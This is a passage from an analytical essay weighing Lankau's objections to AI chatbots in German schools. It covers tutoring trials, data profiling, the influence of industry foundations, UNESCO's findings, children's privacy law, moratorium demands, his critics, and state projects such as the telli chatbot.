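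Falck describes school assistants that a teacher sets up to help pupils without giving them the solution. These are meant to take this decision away from the pupil. The best test of the idea so far is the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish experiment, and the result supports only part of the reply. Pupils who used that chatbot did about as well in the exam as pupils who had none, which shows that the damage is avoidable. Lankau therefore cannot claim that chatbots as such prevent learning.

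But the pupils who had hints did not do measurably better in the exam either, even though they had done far better in practice. They also overestimated how well they had done. For them, the chatbot was roughly the waste of time that the newspaper headline called it, at least if the aim was to learn more than they could from a textbook. The trial in Sierra Leone is more encouraging, because classes there gained from a chatbot that mostly asked questions, though a teacher led every lesson.

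The restricted version in Turkey also included correct solutions and teachers' advice, while the unrestricted one often made mistakes. Some of the restricted version's advantage may therefore have come from accuracy rather than from withholding answers. A school that just tells an assistant not to reveal the solution is copying only part of what the researchers tested.

And the pupils in the experiment could use only the version they were given. At home, if the school's AI assistant won't write an essay, a pupil can open ChatGPT in another tab. No setting in the school's software will prevent that, so teachers who want to know whether their pupils can write will have to watch them do some of their writing in class.

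## Corporate control and the limits he wants on AI in schools

Lankau would object to commercial AI in schools even if it taught well, because of what its providers can find out about the pupils who use it.

### From the login to the digital twin

Lankau's argument starts with the personal login, which lets learning software record everything a pupil does. In his article for teachers, he traces the wish for these records to psychologists such as Hugo Münsterberg, who held in 1912 that everything must be measurable.

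He then argues that whoever holds the data can compute the pupil's personality. He relies on the five-factor model, which psychologists use to describe people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. In his view, the scores show how much strain a person can bear, how hard they are willing to work and even their sexual preferences. Data from phones, browsers and social media make the profile more precise. He calls this profile a digital twin, on which a company can test how the real person will probably behave.

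A company that can predict behaviour can also try to change it, through gentle "nudging" or technology designed to persuade. Lankau thinks children are the most valuable targets. In *Unesco-Bericht zu IT in Schulen fordert mehr Bildungsgerechtigkeit* (2023), an article about a UNESCO report, he calls their data the gold standard, because children think least about the consequences and will be consumers for the longest time.

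The evidence weakens with each step. Nobody disputes the recording, and UNESCO cites an analysis of 163 educational products that governments and others recommended for children during the pandemic. As Lankau quotes it, 89 per cent of them could collect information about children, or did so. Because that figure includes products that were only able to collect information, it doesn't show how many did.

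The personality profile is more doubtful. The psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that a computer can roughly estimate some personality traits from Facebook likes. But people choose likes partly to show who they are. A company can learn a good deal about a pupil's grasp of fractions from a record of their mistakes, but probably very little about how extraverted they are.

Lankau believes that metadata, such as when and with whom people communicate, reveal far more than the mostly trivial content. With a chatbot, the content may well reveal more than the metadata, since a pupil can write about a quarrel at home or a fear of failing the year. His worry about profiles therefore fits generative AI better than the adaptive software for which he first developed it.

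Adaptive software steers pupils towards solving equations, which is an open aim of the curriculum. Lankau gives no example of a school provider using pupils' profiles to influence what they buy or believe. He infers this from the advertising business of the large internet companies. That is a good reason for schools to be careful about their contracts, but it does not support his remark that Asimov's teaching machine can now "hack brains".

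### Who sets the terms of the debate

Lankau also accuses companies of deciding what people may ask about technology in schools. His example is the Forum Bildung Digitalisierung, an association of private foundations, including those of Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom, that promotes digital change in education. He writes that providers cannot show that IT improves learning, so they dismiss the question of whether it does as the wrong one. He says the Forum makes the same argument and that sympathetic teachers, bloggers and "education influencers" repeat it.

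These foundations do work close to policymakers. The conference volume from Forum Bildung Digitalisierung (2025) lists the introduction of telli, a chatbot involving all sixteen states, among the projects on show. Steinhoff's statement for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia takes several of its figures from surveys by the Vodafone and Telekom foundations.

But some of those figures are unwelcome to anyone selling AI. In the Vodafone foundation's survey, 49 per cent of young people in Germany feared that AI would make them forget how to learn. Experts in the Telekom foundation's study expected pupils to lose skills such as writing longer texts. Steinhoff used the surveys in a statement that recommends developing non-commercial chatbots alongside private ones. Lankau is right that foundations influence which questions are studied when they pay for research, but he does not show that they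 dictate the findings.

The employers' federation BDA also argues openly for AI, and its *KI als Chance für gute Bildung* (2026) recommends it even in early education, within limits. Small children could use it to invent and illustrate stories, and its mistakes could give them a first idea of what it cannot do.

### What UNESCO found

Lankau's most prominent source for his criticism of the industry is UNESCO's 2023 report "Technology in education: A tool on whose terms?" The sentence about providers' economic interests that he put in quotation marks on his 2026 slide is his own. He took it from the top of his article, where he presents it as what the report proves.

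UNESCO's wording is more cautious, but its concerns support Lankau's case. UNESCO calls the industry's growing influence on education policy a cause for concern. It also complains that much of the evidence for educational technology comes from the people selling it, citing the publisher Pearson, which paid for its own studies and disputed independent ones that found no effect. In a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 American states, only 11 per cent had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product.

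However, UNESCO also finds that some technology improves some kinds of learning in some contexts. It accepts that a ban can be legitimate where technology harms pupils' well-being or does not help them learn. But it wants pupils to learn about the risks and opportunities of technology, and warns that shielding them from new technology can put them at a disadvantage.

Lankau quotes these passages at length and criticises journalists who reported that UNESCO wanted to banish smartphones from schools. He explains that in the report UNESCO rejects the providers' current business models, not IT as such. His article represents UNESCO's position more fairly than his slide, which makes UNESCO seem to agree with him more than it does.

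### COPPA and the GDPR

In 2024 Lankau wrote that since 1998 the United States has punished storing and analyzing data from children under 13, and that the EU has no corresponding rule. He is wrong about the EU and imprecise about the United States. The American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), allows online services to collect personal data from a child under 13, but generally only if a parent consents first.

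The EU has had a similar rule since its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Under Article 8, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation if the child is under 16. Member states may lower that age to 13, but Germany has kept it at 16, three years above the American limit.

In his April 2026 talk, Lankau presented the GDPR as a Europe-wide legal remedy and listed its focus on protecting people under 16. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 complaint.

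Lankau could have used a gap in Article 8 of the GDPR, which applies only where a service relies on consent. A school that uses software to carry out its duties can often rely on school law instead, though the school must still follow the GDPR's other rules. The EU's AI Act, which Lankau also lists, prohibits AI systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It classes systems as high-risk if they assess learning in order to steer it.

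He would have a better case if he criticised how schools use AI in practice. According to Steinhoff, ChatGPT is by far the leading AI application in German schools, at 44 per cent, although it fails to meet several minimum requirements for school use. Only 23 per cent of schools have central rules on AI. A law does little to protect pupils whose school has never decided which programs they may use.

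### What he demands, and for whom

The signatories of the November 2023 call for a moratorium wanted to halt digitalisation, particularly from nursery to the end of Year 6 (about age 12), until researchers could assess the consequences. Gesellschaft für Bildung und Wissen's *Scientists call for moratorium on digitalisation in kindergartens and schools* summarises the call in English. The signatories objected to using AI to automate teaching and testing in place of missing teachers, and noted that UNESCO recommends AI only from the age of 13. They did not ask for a ban on chatbots for older pupils.

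The list that Lankau presented in April 2026 contains four demands and no end date. None of them mentions AI by name.

| Demand | Whom it affects | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nurseries and primary schools without screens in their teaching | Children up to about 10 in most states | Excludes chatbots by implication |
| A nationwide ban on private smartphones and tablets, and on commercial social media | No age given in the demand itself | Removes one way of reaching a chatbot |
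| More teachers instead of more technology | All ages | Leaves less money for AI but forbids nothing |
| Only school-owned devices, open-source software, no back channel, no profiling of minors | All schools; the profiling ban covers minors | Applies directly to any AI service a school uses |

Elsewhere in the talk, Lankau says children should have no smartphone or constant internet access before 14, or preferably 16, and no social media before 16. He also wants smartphone-free schools and a ban on addictive design.

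Primary school ends after Year 4 in most states, so the screen-free period on the 2026 list is two years shorter than the one in the moratorium. But the moratorium was meant to last only until research results were available, while the newer demand is permanent.

Lankau's demand for independence from technology companies would exclude ChatGPT in its usual form, because every prompt goes to OpenAI's computers. A school authority could still meet the demand by running a language model with publicly available weights on its own servers and deleting the conversations. Lankau also asks for transparent algorithms, which is harder to achieve because even the people who publish a model's weights cannot tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

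In an interview with Allgemeine Zeitung, *Keine Tablets mehr an Grundschulen?* (5 December 2023), Lankau accepts digital media for older pupils if qualified teachers choose them to suit the pupils' age, the subject and the class. On AI he says only that schools must explain why pupils should still write texts themselves instead of just writing prompts. This leaves room for some prompting, but he gives no example of a lesson in which a chatbot would be useful. He makes clear which products teachers should avoid but says very little about how to use the others.

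### His critics and his reply

The GMK, a German association for media education, rejected the moratorium on 11 December 2023. Its *Positionierung zum Moratorium der Digitalisierung in Kitas und Schulen* (2023) argues that the moratorium forces an either-or choice on a debate that should be about how to use media well. Children who photograph leaves and fruit in a wood to make a memory game, for example, are moving about while they learn. Digital media are not always screens, since nurseries also use microphones to let children record their own radio plays. The association adds that nobody had proposed giving nursery children their own devices.

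GMK concedes that the public debate often reduces schooling to a question of technology, that schools must distinguish more carefully between ages, and that children should not have unsupervised access to the internet. It wants independent experts to review commercial products and refuses to leave media education to corporations. On ChatGPT, it asks educators to consider ethics, data protection and sustainability. But its early-childhood group wrote the statement, so it contains little about older students, such as fifteen-year-olds writing essays.

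Missomelius (2023), in *Schieflagen*, is harsher. She accuses the signatories of using studies selectively, including UNESCO's, and points out that their fields range from allergology to criminal law. She calls the idea that devices will replace teachers incorrect and misleading. She is right about what educators intend, but Lankau did not invent the idea. In his 2026 talk, he cites Bill Gates's prediction that people will soon get excellent tutoring without any human involved. Missomelius herself gives high priority to protecting children from companies that collect their data, and thinks criticism of mass spending on hardware is partly justified.

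Both critics could also have argued more forcefully that much of the evidence on screens and health concerns the hours children spend on games, videos and social media at home. A school that locks away its tablets does not shorten those hours, and it loses a chance to talk with pupils about their screen time while they are using the devices.

Lankau had already told the Allgemeine Zeitung that he wanted teachers to choose media on purely educational grounds and did not want to turn back the clock. He said much the same in DW's *Do computers make children 'dumber, not smarter'?* (2023), where he complained that IT and business associations had determined for 40 years what happens in schools.

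His answer is convincing for secondary schools but not for primary schools. In the same newspaper interview, he praises the Scandinavians for their "backward roll" and asks Germany to keep primary schools free of digital technology, which would turn back the clock at least for schools that already have tablets. That may even be the right policy for seven-year-olds, and he would do better to defend it on those grounds.

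### What the states have done instead

*KI-Update der KMK* (Pölert, 2026) reports that the ministers revised their framework for digital education on 16 October 2026, for the first time in ten years. They kept its six areas and added AI skills. According to bildungsklick, these include checking AI-generated content for bias, being open about what one has made with AI, and knowing how to deal with deepfakes. Lankau could accept most of this, since a class can discuss deepfakes without using a chatbot.

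Lankau will like the framework's background less. Pölert, a teacher who blogs about digital education, thinks the framework matters mainly because it brings AILit, an AI skills framework that the OECD helped write, into German schools. Lankau had attacked AILit two months earlier.

The ministers also differ from Lankau on other points. In June 2026 they issued guidelines calling for pupils to learn to understand social media and not merely consume them, according to taz's *Bildungsministerkonferenz* (2026), whereas Lankau wants to keep pupils off social media until they are 16. The federal government and the states have also agreed to spend billions more on digital education, according to bildungsklick's *Bund und Länder bringen Milliardeninvestitionen für die digitale Bildung auf den Weg*.

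Deutscher Bildungsserver's *Berufliche Schulen sollen zu Innovationstreibern für digitales und KI-gestütztes Lernen werden* (2026) describes recommendations that senior education officials approved for vocational schools in November. The recommendations include AI as a personal tutor, equal access to AI for every learner and exams that expressly allow it. They also call for a "sovereign" AI infrastructure that complies with data protection law, which is close to Lankau's own wording.

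The chatbot telli is the most serious attempt so far to meet that kind of objection. FWU, a media institute owned by the sixteen German states, developed it for them. Thuringia introduced it in April 2026, according to FWU's *Thüringen bringt KI-Chatbot telli an seine Schulen* (2026). An answer to a question in Bavaria's parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, deals with the cost of renaming it AIS.chat. heise online's *Chatbot for schools* describes telli as a layer between users and various models, including some from OpenAI and Meta, rather than a language model of its own.

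The Berlin government described how telli works in a March 2026 reply to a member of the state parliament (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Was genau hat der Senat mit KI-Systemen in unseren Schulen vor?*, 2026). Pupils open telli with a link or QR code. Several pupils can share one code, and nobody can match it to a particular child. Only the browser stores their chats, and it deletes them when the pupil closes the tab. The states hold the source code and could hire another company to run the service.

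Without a personal login, a provider cannot easily build up a record of one pupil over months, let alone a digital twin, but telli cannot track the pupil's progress over that time either. In the same reply, the Berlin government hopes that AI will recognise pupils' progress and suggest their next steps, which an anonymous chatbot can do only within a single conversation. Lankau is right that software needs data about a pupil to adapt to them over a school year. A state that wants this will have to keep and protect such records.

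Telli does not fully cut the back channel either. Some of its models run at Microsoft in Ireland, and Berlin does not exclude American models, so a prompt may still reach a company's computers, along with any name or family secret a pupil types into it. Berlin relies mainly on telling users not to enter personal data and mentions a technical filter only as a possible addition.

The states also ignore his age limits. *KI für alle* (2025), a Bavarian government press release, announces telli and other AI tools for every type of school and every age group. In Berlin, schools and teachers decide for themselves whether to use telli, so a primary school there can follow Lankau's advice.

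Berlin's draft law on AI in schools would require the government to evaluate data protection after one year and then every three years. It would not require anyone to check whether pupils learn more with the chatbot, which Lankau and the other signatories wanted to know before schools went any further.
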